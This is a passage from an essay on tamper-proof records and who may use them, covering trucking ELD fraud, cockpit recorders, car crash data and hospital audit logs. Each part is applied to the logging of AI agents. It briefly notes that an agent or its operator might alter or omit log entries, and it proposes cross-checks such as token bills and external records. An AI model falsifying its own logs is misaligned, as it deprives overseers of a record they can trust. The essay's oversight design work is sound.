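The evidence for more speeding is stronger than the evidence about crashes. The government had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents Unsafe Driving Behavior Says Report* gives weekly averages from an early version of the study of 1,717 crashes before the mandate, 1,912 during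 the first months and 1,703 under strict enforcement. The predicted benefit, about 35 crashes a week, was only about 2% of the pre-mandate average, so a study covering a few months of strict enforcement could easily have missed it. The temporary rise to 1,912 doesn't prove harm either, because those months were mostly in winter.

The University of Arkansas summary goes further, suggesting that the mandate may have contributed to an overall increase in crashes. This is possible, but the weekly averages do not establish it. The study does show that a recorder can make people obey the rule it monitors without making them safer.

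### When the recorder's maker helps the cheat

European cheats mostly had to defeat a device that its manufacturer had tried to make secure, while some American truckers could buy one that was easy to falsify. According to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*, FMCSA let manufacturers certify that their own ELDs met the rules, and later acknowledged that this had let non-compliant devices onto its register and allowed revoked ones to return.

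In December 2025, FMCSA began checking applications before listing a device. CDLLife (2025) reports that staff verify the company's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, then compare the application with those for active and revoked products. The new process is stricter, but *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025) notes that it did not require certification by an independent company.

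The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) revoked 38 electronic logging devices in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). On 12 November 2026, it removed 133 from its list, including 12 that their providers had withdrawn. The agency alleged that some providers ran support lines that trucking companies could call to erase driving time, and that others uploaded false logs while an inspector was checking the truck (Lockridge, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, 2026). Companies have 60 days to replace the revoked devices, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026).

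Some of the logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph. A truck that covers 650 miles in ten hours averages 65 mph, but if someone cuts the recorded driving time to five hours without changing the distance, the average doubles to 130 mph. The provider apparently overlooked the fact that distance can expose a false record of time, which British inspectors already knew in the 1990s.

Drivers have long invented co-drivers to account for extra hours, and the practice continues in a new form. Anderson found drivers passing off hitch-hikers as colleagues. FreightWaves' *Inside DOT’s New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* describes a truck that killed three people in Virginia while its company was using a "ghost driver" scheme run from Lithuania.

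Removing a device from the register may leave its software in use. *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (CCJ, 2026) reports that in May 2026 FMCSA revoked two products that shared an address and ownership with a third, which drivers' sworn statements had linked to an on-demand editing service. *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that dozens of registered devices may run on the same few software platforms. A register that identified the software as well as the brand would make it harder to sell a banned product under a new name.

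The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade group for trucking companies, wants independent certification like Canada's. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) describes an analysis, cited by ATA, in which fleets with tampering violations had a 56% higher crash rate. Tampering may not have caused all of the difference, because a company that falsifies logs may also neglect its brakes. *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that OOIDA, which had fought the ELD mandate, also supported the removals. Drivers who keep honest logs lose work to competitors who promise delivery times that can't be met legally.

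Independent certification would keep out badly designed devices, but a provider could start editing logs after its device passed the test, so ATA is right to want closer oversight of providers as well.

### Choosing a second signal for an agent

An AI agent's operator is in much the same position as a haulage company. The operator chooses the logging software, pays the supplier and may benefit from a false log. Some agents can also write to their own logs. Encryption and hashes cannot show that an entry was true when it was written, so a reviewer needs a second signal that neither the agent nor its operator can change.

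A reviewer can easily check an agent's log against the model supplier's bill. Suppliers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. If an agent's log for one month contains 40 million tokens but the supplier charged for 52 million, the log is missing 12 million, or 23% of the tokens billed. Like an odometer, the bill cannot show where the missing activity took place, but it gives the reviewer a reason to look. Some of the difference may be innocent, for example if the software retried failed requests without logging them, so the operator should first measure the normal gap. An operator that runs its own model has no such bill and would need a rougher measure, such as a cloud company's record of computing time.

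The total can match even when individual entries are false, so the reviewer also needs outside records, such as bank statements or an email provider's list of sent messages. The bank or provider should send these directly to the reviewer, because an operator that can alter its log can also alter a bank statement it downloads.

An agent log can also contain the equivalent of a ghost driver. If it shows one employee approving 400 payments in ten minutes, an average of one every 1.5 seconds, either the employee didn't read them or a program was using the employee's account. The company's login records or holiday calendar may show which.

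Comparing two records is useful only if they have separate sources. Most lorries' speed limiters took their reading from the tachograph, so a driver who falsified the tachograph's reading could make the limiter's reading false too, and agreement between them was little evidence that either was accurate. Similarly, an agent's log and its operator's dashboard may both depend on the gateway that handles the agent's tool calls, in which case a payment that the gateway misses will be absent from both.

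## Limiting what the record may be used for: cockpit recordings

American truck drivers had to sue their regulator before it protected them from harassment, but airline pilots had some protection from the start. When the FAA first required cockpit voice recorders (CVRs) in 1964, it said it would not use the recordings to punish crews. Congress and international bodies have since added other limits on use, each binding different people. American pilots are now well protected from the regulator, less protected from their employers, and least protected from prosecutors in other countries.

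### What the FAA promised

When the FAA fines someone or acts against a licence, it may by default use as evidence any record it requires, according to the eCFR's text of its enforcement rules. The rules on cockpit voice recorders make an exception. If an accident or serious incident ends a flight, the operator must keep the recording for at least 60 days, but the eCFR's current text says that the FAA does not use the recording in such cases. For airlines, the same exception is in 14 CFR 121.359(h).

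The promise limits what evidence the FAA can use, but the FAA can still penalise the offence. Suppose two pilots are chatting about their holidays and descend below their permitted altitude. The FAA cannot use the recording of their chat to suspend their licences, but it can still use radar data or the controller's account.

At first, the promise covered airlines and charter companies but not private or corporate flights. In 1983, the NTSB asked the FAA to extend it to those flights because this would encourage operators to install recorders voluntarily. The FAA later did so and gave the same reason. Both agencies were using the promise to get more recordings as well as to be fair to pilots.

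Congress extended the limit to employers in 2024. Section 366 of that year's aviation law requires 25-hour recorders in airliners. It also bars the FAA and the operators of those aircraft from using a CVR recording to fine or discipline crew members or act against their licences, but explicitly allows government agencies to use recordings in criminal investigations.

### Publishing a recording or using it in court

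Under section 1114(c) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB may not publish any part of a cockpit sound or video recording. It must, however, publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, either at its public hearing or, if there is no hearing, when it releases most of the other factual reports. Congress passed the ban in 1982 and extended it to video in 2000. Since 2018, the NTSB has also had to publish relevant still images, after hiding anything that readily identifies a person.

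The FAA's advisory committee on recorders wants the NTSB to publish only a summary of the transcript. This would spare crews some embarrassment, but it would make the NTSB's findings harder to check. For example, nobody could judge the dispute over the first officer's words on EgyptAir 990 from a summary written by one side.

Section 1154 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* covers court cases. Suppose a passenger's widow sues an airline and claims that the captain was too tired to fly. The published transcript contains his words but not how he sounded. She would have to go through several steps to get the recording:

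1. Her lawyers cannot demand it in the ordinary exchange of evidence before a trial, so they ask the judge for it.
2. The judge listens to the recording in private.
3. The judge may release it only if the published transcript does not give her enough information for a fair trial and the recording is necessary to provide it.
4. The judge must restrict it to that case and to people who need it there, and must seal it if it becomes evidence.

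This is a good compromise because it protects the crew's privacy without letting the airline withhold decisive evidence. The widow may need the recording because the same section bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. If the NTSB concluded that the captain was tired, she could not show the jury that conclusion.

The procedure also applies to criminal cases. Prosecutors used it when they wanted a jury to hear the recording from United flight 93, one of the aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001.

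### The international balancing test

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the international standard. Under standard 5.12 of its Annex 13, a country that investigates an accident may not release cockpit recordings or transcripts for purposes other than the investigation. A designated authority can make an exception if the benefit outweighs the likely harm, at home and abroad, to that investigation and future ones. The FAA's advisory committee reproduces the standard in an appendix to its report.

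This test is difficult to apply. A prosecutor or a bereaved family can explain exactly why they need a recording. The harm from releasing it is that pilots may be less open in future investigations, which is hard to prove because no one can say which pilots or investigations would be affected. The outcome therefore usually depends on whether the judge requires proof of that harm before refusing release.

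Another ICAO standard, in Annex 6, protects voice recordings more strictly than flight data. Airlines may use data from the flight data recorder (FDR) for maintenance and monitoring their flights, but they may use a CVR transcript in safety programmes only if it is relevant to a safety event and they have removed the names.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it bars | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
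| 14 CFR 121.359(h) | The FAA | Using an airline's CVR recording for fines or licence action | Using other evidence of the same offence |
| Section 366 of the 2024 law | The FAA and airlines | The same uses, plus discipline | Criminal investigations |
| Section 1114(c) | The NTSB | Publishing the recording | Publishing the relevant transcript |
| Section 1154 | Parties to a US court case | Demanding the recording from the other side | Release by a judge, if a fair trial requires it |
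| Annex 13, standard 5.12 | The country investigating | Any use outside the investigation | Release if the benefit outweighs the harm |

### Monitoring ordinary flights

Airlines analyse data from quick access recorders in programmes called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). Software searches the data for events such as an approach that was too fast. The airline removes the crew's names, and only a gatekeeper, usually a pilot from the union, can connect an event to the crew. If the data don't explain why an approach was steep, the gatekeeper can telephone the pilots and pass on their explanation without naming them.

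The FAA may not use data from an approved programme for enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Part 193 of its regulations also protects safety information from public disclosure, but only if a company submitted it voluntarily. The committee wants the FAA to treat data from compulsory monitoring as "voluntarily" submitted. The committee knows of operators that have the equipment to record flight data but refuse to use it because they fear liability.

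Their refusal is a good reason to protect voluntary programmes but a weaker one to protect compulsory programmes, because an operator that refused to record would be breaking the law. If the FAA wants to protect compulsory data anyway, it should do so openly instead of pretending that companies volunteered it.

A company studying how its employees use AI agents could appoint a similar gatekeeper. Its safety team would work from a log without names, and the gatekeeper, an employee representative, could contact the people involved. The original log would still have to identify whoever approved each payment, because a supervisor or a court may need to know.

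### Objections to the 25-hour recorder

When the FAA proposed lengthening cockpit recordings from two hours to 25, it received 114 comments, 37 of which discussed privacy. Thirteen individuals and five pilots' organisations worried about unauthorised release of recordings. Fourteen individuals and one pilots' union feared discipline or prosecution. Four individuals and the Teamsters union expected pilots to talk less openly, because an employer might misinterpret what they said. Three individuals thought safety outweighed the crew's privacy.

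Three others pointed out that a longer recording includes earlier flights. If flights last two and a half hours on average, a 25-hour recording holds ten of them. An inquiry into the last flight could then expose the conversations of crews who had nothing to do with it. Investigators could prevent much of this by copying only the relevant flight, unless they had a reason to listen to the others.

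The FAA replied that its own promise applies to recordings of any length, and that nobody had reported it misusing or leaking one. But it said that what an owner does with a recording after getting the recorder back is "beyond FAA's regulatory reach", and told pilots to raise such concerns with the operators.

The FAA's answer understates the protections that apply to airlines. Section 366 of the 2024 law already bars airlines from using the recordings to discipline crews, and it requires the FAA to write rules by May 2027 to protect the recordings from unauthorised disclosure. The answer fits smaller business jets better, since the law doesn't cover most of them, though they will also need 25-hour recorders.

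The advisory committee suggested that the NTSB erase each recorder before returning it, which would keep the airline from misusing the recording. The FAA could do the same after its own investigations. But most recorders never go to an investigator, so erasing them at that stage would not stop an airline from downloading a recording after an ordinary flight.

### When police and prosecutors ask

In June 1995, an Ansett New Zealand airliner crashed near Palmerston North, killing four people. The police wanted the cockpit recording for a criminal investigation, and the courts ruled that they could have it. Pilots responded by disabling their recorders. Parliament later restricted the use of such recordings against crews. A jury eventually acquitted the captain of manslaughter.

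British courts have released recordings without a similar revolt. In 2015, the Court of Session in Edinburgh gave Scotland's chief prosecutor the recording from a helicopter that had crashed off Shetland two years earlier, killing four passengers. Pilots' representatives had opposed the release.

In 2016, the High Court in London ruled on police access to records from the Shoreham air show crash, in which a vintage jet had killed 11 people. It allowed the police to have film from cockpit cameras but not the pilot's statements to the accident investigators. The judges thought that releasing the statements would discourage future witnesses from speaking openly. Releasing the film carried much less of this risk, because no law had required the cameras and they had not recorded the pilot speaking in confidence.

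This is a sensible way to apply the balancing test. A court can ask whether the evidence would have existed if people had known that the police might get it. A pilot who knows this may refuse to talk to an investigator, but a working FDR will still record the aircraft's altitude.

### Air India flight 171

India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) has taken a stricter position than the British courts. In its preliminary report on the Ahmedabad crash of June 2025, the Bureau paraphrased the pilots' exchange about the fuel switches but did not identify which pilot asked why the other had cut off the fuel.

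The captain's father, a campaign group and a law student asked India's Supreme Court for an independent, court-supervised investigation. They argue that nobody can trust the official investigation without independent access to the cockpit voice recorder (Mohanty, 2026, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*).

The AAIB opposed them in July 2026. In an affidavit quoted in Yadav's *Air India crash report likely in Oct*, it called the ban on disclosing cockpit sound and images "an absolute statutory prohibition". It also said that the sole purpose of its investigation was to improve safety, not to apportion blame. According to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026), the AAIB thinks the ban covers any outside committee as well as the public.

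The AAIB seems to have overstated its case. As its affidavit describes it, Rule 17(5) of India's investigation rules forbids disclosure to the public, which does not include a judge listening in private. The AAIB also relies on Rule 17(1) and Annex 13, but Annex 13 lets a designated authority weigh the benefits of disclosure, so it does not require an absolute ban.

In this case, a limit meant to protect pilots is keeping a pilot's father from evidence that might clear his son. He has good reason to want to check the official account. CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) reports that the AAIB has prepared a transcript and carried out a psychological autopsy, a study of a dead person's state of mind. The AAIB did not name the person in its filing.

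On 28 July, the government told the court that it would submit the draft final report in a sealed cover in the first week of October, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). On 18 November, the government's lawyer said the investigation was almost over and asked for two or three more weeks. The final report was still not public in early December.

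With a sealed report, the judges could read the AAIB's conclusions but could not check its transcript without hearing the recording. The American procedure would work better here. The AAIB would publish the relevant transcript, and a judge would listen to the recording in private and decide whether the petitioners needed more.

### Whether use limits make people more candid

Supporters say use limits protect candour, but they rarely distinguish between talking freely in the cockpit, cooperating with investigators and agreeing to record at all. The evidence about cockpit talk is weak. Some commenters on the 25-hour rule predicted that pilots would censor themselves, but the FAA's account of their comments mentions no measurements. Pilots have worked beside microphones since the 1960s, and they have to talk to each other to fly safely. While two-hour and 25-hour recorders are both in service,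 researchers could test the prediction by having observers in the cockpit compare how crews talk with each type.

There is better evidence that fear affects whether a recording exists. Pilots in New Zealand disabled recorders, and American operators have refused to use equipment. But the New Zealand pilots were protesting as a group, so their behaviour does not show what one worried pilot would do. The committee that reported the American refusals included operators and unions that want more protection, and it did not say how many operators had refused.

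Limits on use also help get recorders installed. A working paper in the committee's report says that pilots' unions will oppose cameras and other new recording technology in airliners until the law prevents misuse. Their opposition is a bargaining position, but regulators have to deal with it whether or not the unions' fears are realistic.

The risk of prosecution is small. The paper cites a 2010 book that found 57 prosecutions of aviation workers worldwide since 1956, or about one a year, with air traffic controllers, mechanics and managers charged as well as pilots. Recordings can also leak, since one country's law cannot prevent a leak in another, and the paper lists several that reached the media after crashes, including those of Gol flight 1907 and Germanwings flight 9525.

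Victims lose very little if an airline cannot use a recording to discipline a pilot, but they may lose their case if a court cannot hear the recording. The argument for use limits is therefore strongest when applied to employers and regulators, and weakest when a judge has listened in private and found the recording necessary. Under an absolute ban, victims bear a definite loss for the sake of a benefit to future investigations that nobody has measured.

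### Whose candour matters for an AI agent

An AI model has no licence, job or reputation to lose, so promising not to punish it would achieve nothing. A use limit on agent logs would instead have to protect the people and companies around the model, whose interests differ. Training a model on its own logs might change what it writes in them, but a use limit aimed at courts or employers would not prevent that.

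Employees are in the position most like the pilots'. If the company searches the log for people to punish, a clerk who approves a payment the agent got wrong may hide the mistake or start using a personal AI account. An employer could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that it discovers only through the detailed log. As with FOQA, the promise should not cover deliberate acts.

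The operator decides how much to log and how soon to delete the logs. Most agent logging is voluntary, as cockpit recording was on many private flights in the 1980s, so limiting how logs may be used could encourage operators to record more. But the operator is the company that an injured customer is most likely to sue, and a law that kept the whole log out of court would protect the operator and harm the customer.

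Developers may worry instead that a log will reveal their confidential instructions or how their model works, so they need confidentiality more than immunity. Section 1114(b) provides a model in US law. It lets the NTSB share trade secrets with a court that will keep them confidential, and publish them to protect health and safety after notifying the companies concerned and letting them comment.

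The best arrangement would treat records of an agent's actions differently from records of its reasoning, much as ICAO treats flight data differently from voice recordings. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's money into the wrong account and the supplier sues. The supplier should be able to get the record of tool calls and approvals through the usual legal process. If that record does not explain the mistake, a judge could privately read the agent's written reasoning and its full conversation with the clerk who was using it, then release whatever the supplier needs for a fair trial. The regulator could use the record of actions to fine the operator, but not the reasoning or the conversation.

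Such a law would have to cover copies. In 2018, an engineer in the cockpit of an Air Niugini airliner used his phone to film the approach, which ended in a crash short of the runway. Investigators later published images from the film, and parts of it are on YouTube with the pilots recognisable. According to the committee's working paper, no international standard protects recordings from personal devices. An agent's conversation may similarly exist in the operator's log, the model supplier's records and an employee's screenshots, so a limit that binds only the operator would be easy to get around.

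Operators could also abuse the protection by storing ordinary emails and contracts in the protected log, so the law should leave those documents as available to a court as they were before. An operator that deliberately deletes or alters part of the log should lose the protection, because it is only worth granting in return for a complete record.

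## Settling who owns the record: crash data in cars

Limits on using a record matter only to people who can get it. Investigators take the flight recorders after an air crash, but a car's event data recorder (EDR) is inside a privately owned vehicle, and the police, an insurer, the manufacturer and the person the car hit may want to read it. US law makes the car's owner the owner of the data. EU law avoids much of the dispute by forbidding the recorder to store anything that identifies the car or its owner. Legislators wrote both laws for a small box inside the car, but manufacturers can now hold much more data on their own servers.

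### Encouraging recorders or requiring them

In 2006, NHTSA set a US standard for EDRs but let manufacturers decide whether to fit them. It wanted to encourage voluntary development and spare manufacturers and buyers the cost of a mandate. By 2012 it favored a mandate. About 92% of 2010 models had some kind of EDR, and NHTSA thought the makers of the other 8% would not add one unless required to.

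The proposed mandate drew more than 1,000 comments, over 950 of them from individuals. Most raised privacy concerns, and many people wrongly believed that the recorder would have to log their location or driving all the time. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in February 2019. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019) attributes the withdrawal to the fact that 99.6% of new light vehicles from model year 2017 already had an EDR that met the standard, not to the privacy concerns.

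That made a mandate look pointless, but manufacturers were still free to remove the recorders, and that freedom later helped them get the 20-second rule postponed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) has required an event data recorder (EDR) in new types of car and van since July 2022, and in all new cars and vans since July 2024. The recorder must be impossible to deactivate. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *“Black Boxes” in Passenger Vehicles* describes an earlier US House bill that would have banned the sale of new cars unless their owners could control the recording.

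| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Must a new car have an EDR? | No, though nearly all do | Yes |
| May the data identify the car? | Yes, but safety researchers must not disclose its identification number | No |
| Who may have the data? | The owner or lessee, and others under five exceptions | National authorities, but only for accident research and analysis |

### What an investigator can do with the data

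European EDR data must show the car's exact type, variant and version, including its safety systems. A researcher could therefore use data from thousands of crashes, without knowing who owned the cars, to check whether those with a new version of automatic braking hit things at lower speeds than those with the old one.

Investigating a single crash is harder. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), the technical standard that the EU applies, leaves out the location, the driver's details, and the date and time of the crash. The recorder must have room for at least three events, so an investigator may have to work out which one matches the crash. The main clue is a count of how many times someone has switched the car on. If the count was 4,212 when the investigator downloaded the data, someone had switched the car on only twice since an event recorded at 4,210, and an event recorded at 3,900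 must be an older crash.

The data is also less anonymous than it looks, because the person who downloads it knows whose car it came from. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 26.1.2022* (2022) forbids wireless access, so somebody has to connect a cable to the car's data port or, if the crash has broken the port, to the recorder itself. The driver's main protection is the limit on how the data may be used. That limit seems to stop national authorities from using the data to prosecute a driver, but the regulation does not expressly address lawsuits between private people.

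American investigators can tie crash data to a named driver and use it in court. In one Massachusetts prosecution, the event data recorder showed that the defendant was driving at 58 mph five seconds before a fatal crash. The American model is therefore better for establishing responsibility, while the European model is better for learning which cars and safety systems work.

### Making the owner of the car the owner of the data

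American states legislated before Congress did. JD Supra's *Vehicle Event Data Recorders* counts 17 states with laws protecting EDR data, some with as many as seven exceptions. New Jersey's law gives the owner access to the data and requires police to get a warrant, according to Winston & Strawn's *New Jersey Passes Vehicle Data Recorder Privacy Law* (2015).

There was no federal rule on ownership until December 2015, when Congress passed the Driver Privacy Act as part of a large transport law, the *FAST Act* (2015). Data in an EDR now belong to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. Nobody else may access them unless one of five exceptions applies:

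- A court or an administrative authority authorises it.
- The owner or lessee consents.
- Federal investigators need the data for a safety investigation and do not disclose the owner's identity.
- Someone needs the data to arrange emergency medical care after a crash.
- Researchers use the data to study traffic safety and do not disclose the owner's identity.

This gives a clear answer when one person owns and drives the car, but it works less well when the owner and driver are different people. If an employee crashes a company car, the data belong to the company, even though they describe the employee's driving. If an insurer pays for a wrecked car and takes ownership of it, a literal reading would make the insurer the owner of the data. A pedestrian hit by the car doesn't own the data and needs the owner's consent or a court order to get them.

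The consent exception is also very broad, because an owner can consent by "agreeing to a subscription" that describes how the company will retrieve and use the data. Few people read such terms, so many owners may give away control of the data when they sign up for a navigation or emergency service. The Act sets no penalty for taking data without permission.

### Whether the police need a warrant

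The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable government searches, and police generally need a warrant to search. For years, many police downloaded EDR data without one. Harper (2020), in *Automobile Event Data Recorders, and the Future of the Fourth Amendment*, cites a 2009 survey in which Texas police departments downloaded the data in 66% of fatal or possibly fatal crashes and 41% of those with serious injuries. By 2019, courts in five states had considered warrantless downloads, and they disagreed about whether these were searches.

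In *People v. Diaz* (2013), police had downloaded data from a driver's car more than a year after a fatal crash. A California court held that she could not expect her speed and braking to be private, because anyone could have watched her car on a public road or measured its speed with a radar gun. But nobody had done either, and an officer who testified about her speed conceded that he had got it from the recorder.

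A Florida appeals court rejected this reasoning four years later. Charles Worsham had crashed at high speed, killing his passenger. Police impounded the car, downloaded the data 12 days later, and applied for a warrant four days after that. The application failed because they had already done the search. Judge Gross wrote in *State of Florida v. Charles Wiley Worsham, Jr* (2017) that the recorder holds more than a bystander could see, and that extracting the data takes special equipment and training. He also cited the Driver Privacy Act as evidence that people expect the data to be private. A dissenting judge replied that Worsham's recorder, unlike a phone, contained no photographs, passwords or location history.

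Georgia's supreme court used a simpler argument in *Mobley v. State* (2019), a case about a crash that killed two people. According to Proskauer's *Warrantless Retrieval of Electronic Automobile Data Held to Be Unreasonable Search* (2019), the court held that retrieving the data was a search regardless of the driver's expectations of privacy. Harper explains that the court relied on the officers' physical intrusion into the car. The trial court should therefore have excluded the evidence. A Missouri court had also relied on physical intrusion, while a New York court had decided that the Fourth Amendment protected the data but that police did not need a warrant.

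The Florida and Georgia courts were right to require a warrant, because getting one takes the police little effort. Worsham's car was in a police pound for 12 days before anyone touched the recorder, which gave police plenty of time to ask a judge. But Harper notes that the warrant rule has many exceptions, including one that lets police search a car if they have good reason to believe it contains evidence of a crime.

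### When the data leave the car

Neither argument works well for data on a manufacturer's server, because police can get it without entering the car and nobody needs a special cable.

A Supreme Court decision may fill part of this gap. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain Google's Location History through a geofence warrant, which demands data on devices in a particular area at a particular time. Venable's *Navigating Chatrie* (2026) predicts that the reasoning will affect carmakers that hold similar data. That reasoning is more likely to protect a record of months of journeys than one of a few seconds of braking, because journeys can reveal where someone worships or which doctor they see.

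The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not stop a manufacturer from using the data or help an injured person get it. The Driver Privacy Act does not fill this gap, because it adopts NHTSA's definition of an event data recorder, which excludes sound and video. If a car's cameras record the five seconds before a crash and the car sends the video to its manufacturer, the Act does not give the car's owner ownership of the video.

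Congress left some of this gap on purpose. In its report on the bill, *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation said that the definition should not hold back autonomous vehicles, and that the EDR would be "discrete" from the equipment that operates them. As a result, the ownership rule covers the simplest record in the car but may miss the most informative ones.

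The European rules have a similar gap. EDR data must stay in the car until someone lawfully retrieves them or the recorder overwrites them, but this applies only to the EDR, so a manufacturer could measure the same speed and braking with another system and transmit the results. The EU's general data protection law would then give the driver a right to a copy of any personal data, but a pedestrian would find it harder to argue that a record of somebody else's driving was personal data about her.

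### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Florida shows why this matters to the people a car injures. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. He was severely injured.

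An ordinary EDR could show McGee's speed and whether he braked, but not whether the car's cameras had detected the SUV. The plaintiffs needed to know that because they blamed Autopilot as well as the driver. The car had recorded much more than an EDR does. Soon after the crash, it sent Tesla a bundle of data that included camera video, then deleted its own copy.

When the plaintiffs asked for these data, Tesla said it did not have them. The plaintiffs' expert eventually recovered them from the car's Autopilot computer, because deleting a file usually removes only the computer's reference to it and the contents remain in memory until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing the evidence, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

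On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla has to pay $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo and $19.5 million to the estate of Benavides, and that the jurors added punitive damages of $200 million. The jury did not have to give reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered data influenced it. But the argument over the data cannot have helped Tesla. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that trust in the company came up several times in the trial, including in closing arguments.

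In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects to the punitive damages and to any legal duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. Three states want the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, so the limit would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. Because these arguments concern product liability and money, the decision may barely address who should have had the data.

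Even with McGee's consent as the car's owner, the plaintiffs would still have needed to know that the data existed, and Tesla was in the best position to tell them. They succeeded because the wreck still held a recoverable copy and they could pay an expert to find it.

### Recording who was in control

As cars do more of the driving, investigators also need to know whether a person or the software was in control. An EDR can show that the brakes came on without showing which of them applied the brakes. UN rules on automated lane keeping therefore require a separate recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The recorder logs when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. EU law also requires special recorders in automated vehicles.

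The DSSAD's entries are much simpler than camera footage, but they include the date and time, which the UN standard for ordinary EDRs leaves out. Suppose a car signals its driver to take over at 14:03:12, the driver takes the wheel at 14:03:18 and the car hits a barrier at 14:03:20. The log shows that the driver was in control at impact, but had been for only two seconds, which may not have been long enough to avoid the barrier.

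A record of who was in control cannot settle responsibility by itself, because a company could program its software to hand over control just before a crash and then blame the driver. The request to take over is as important as the handover, because it shows how much warning the driver had. An AI agent that passes a failing task to an employee should log both the request and the handover, along with what it told the employee about the problem.

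### Who should be able to get an agent's log

Companies often buy access to an AI agent from a vendor, and the vendor usually stores the log on its own servers. Suppose a letting company uses a vendor's agent to arrange repairs. An employee asks it to cancel duplicate bookings, but it cancels the only visit booked to fix a leaking pipe, and a tenant's ceiling collapses.

The letting company needs the log to find out whether the agent will do this again and whether the vendor is to blame. The employee may need it to show that she gave a sensible instruction. The tenant needs it to prove her claim, but she has no contract with the vendor and may not even know that an agent was involved. The vendor has a legitimate interest in not disclosing its confidential instructions.

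If the law followed the Driver Privacy Act, the log would belong to the letting company. This would stop the vendor from treating its customer's records as its own, but neither the employee nor the tenant would own the log, just as neither an employee who crashes a company car nor the pedestrian they hit owns the crash data. Europe's approach would not help them either, and it would be harder to apply to agents. An EDR stores speeds and brake positions, so removing a few identifiers does much to anonymise its data, but an agent's log may be full of names, addresses and private messages.

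It would be better to give each party a right to the part it needs, whoever owns the log:

| Party | What it should be able to get |
|---|---|
| The company using the agent | The full log of its own agents, except the vendor's confidential instructions |
| The employee | Her instructions and approvals, and what the agent showed her |
| The person harmed | The agent's actions that affected her, and more if a court orders it |
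| The vendor | A copy for fixing faults and defending itself |

These rights would be worth little if only the vendor knew what it had stored, so the vendor should give the company using the agent a list of the records from each task, with a hash of each record and the date it will be deleted. If the vendor later says that a record never existed, the company can produce the list. Once anyone reports harm, even someone who is not the vendor's customer, the vendor should have to stop deleting the relevant records.

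This is more urgent for agents than for cars because an agent may leave no physical evidence. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* could take the car's computer to an expert. The tenant might find the cancelled booking in the plumber's system, but if the vendor has deleted the only copy of the log, she has no access to a computer from which anyone could recover it. A promise of access, like the ones storage companies give securities regulators, would help only if the vendor still had the log. The duty to preserve the log should therefore come from the law, so that a vendor cannot waive that duty in its subscription terms.

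## Using access logs in a dispute: electronic health records

US law requires hospitals to log who uses each patient's chart. The log is mainly a security measure, meant to catch staff who look up records without permission. Lawyers for injured patients also want it because it may show when a doctor wrote a note or whether anyone opened a test result. But the log covers only what people did in the software, and they may have done much of their work elsewhere.

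### What the log contains

Certified software must record the user, the patient, the date and time, the data involved and the type of action, such as viewing, adding, changing, deleting, printing or copying. *Health Record Audit Trails*, a law firm's guide, lists these fields but warns that two hospitals' logs may look completely different because software companies use different formats.

None of these fields shows whether the user read or understood the page. If a doctor opens a blood test at 9:00 and does nothing else on the computer until 9:10, she may have spent those ten minutes studying it or talking on the phone. Some logs don't even record how long a page stayed open. OpenEMR's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance (MU3)* explains that the developers of this open-source record system dropped duration of access from the log because they thought certification did not cover it.

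A log may also show that a record changed without showing how. Maalouf and Abramson's *Audit Trail Use in Medical Negligence Cases* describes a medical practice whose first log showed that someone had edited the chart but not what they had changed.

### Where the duty comes from

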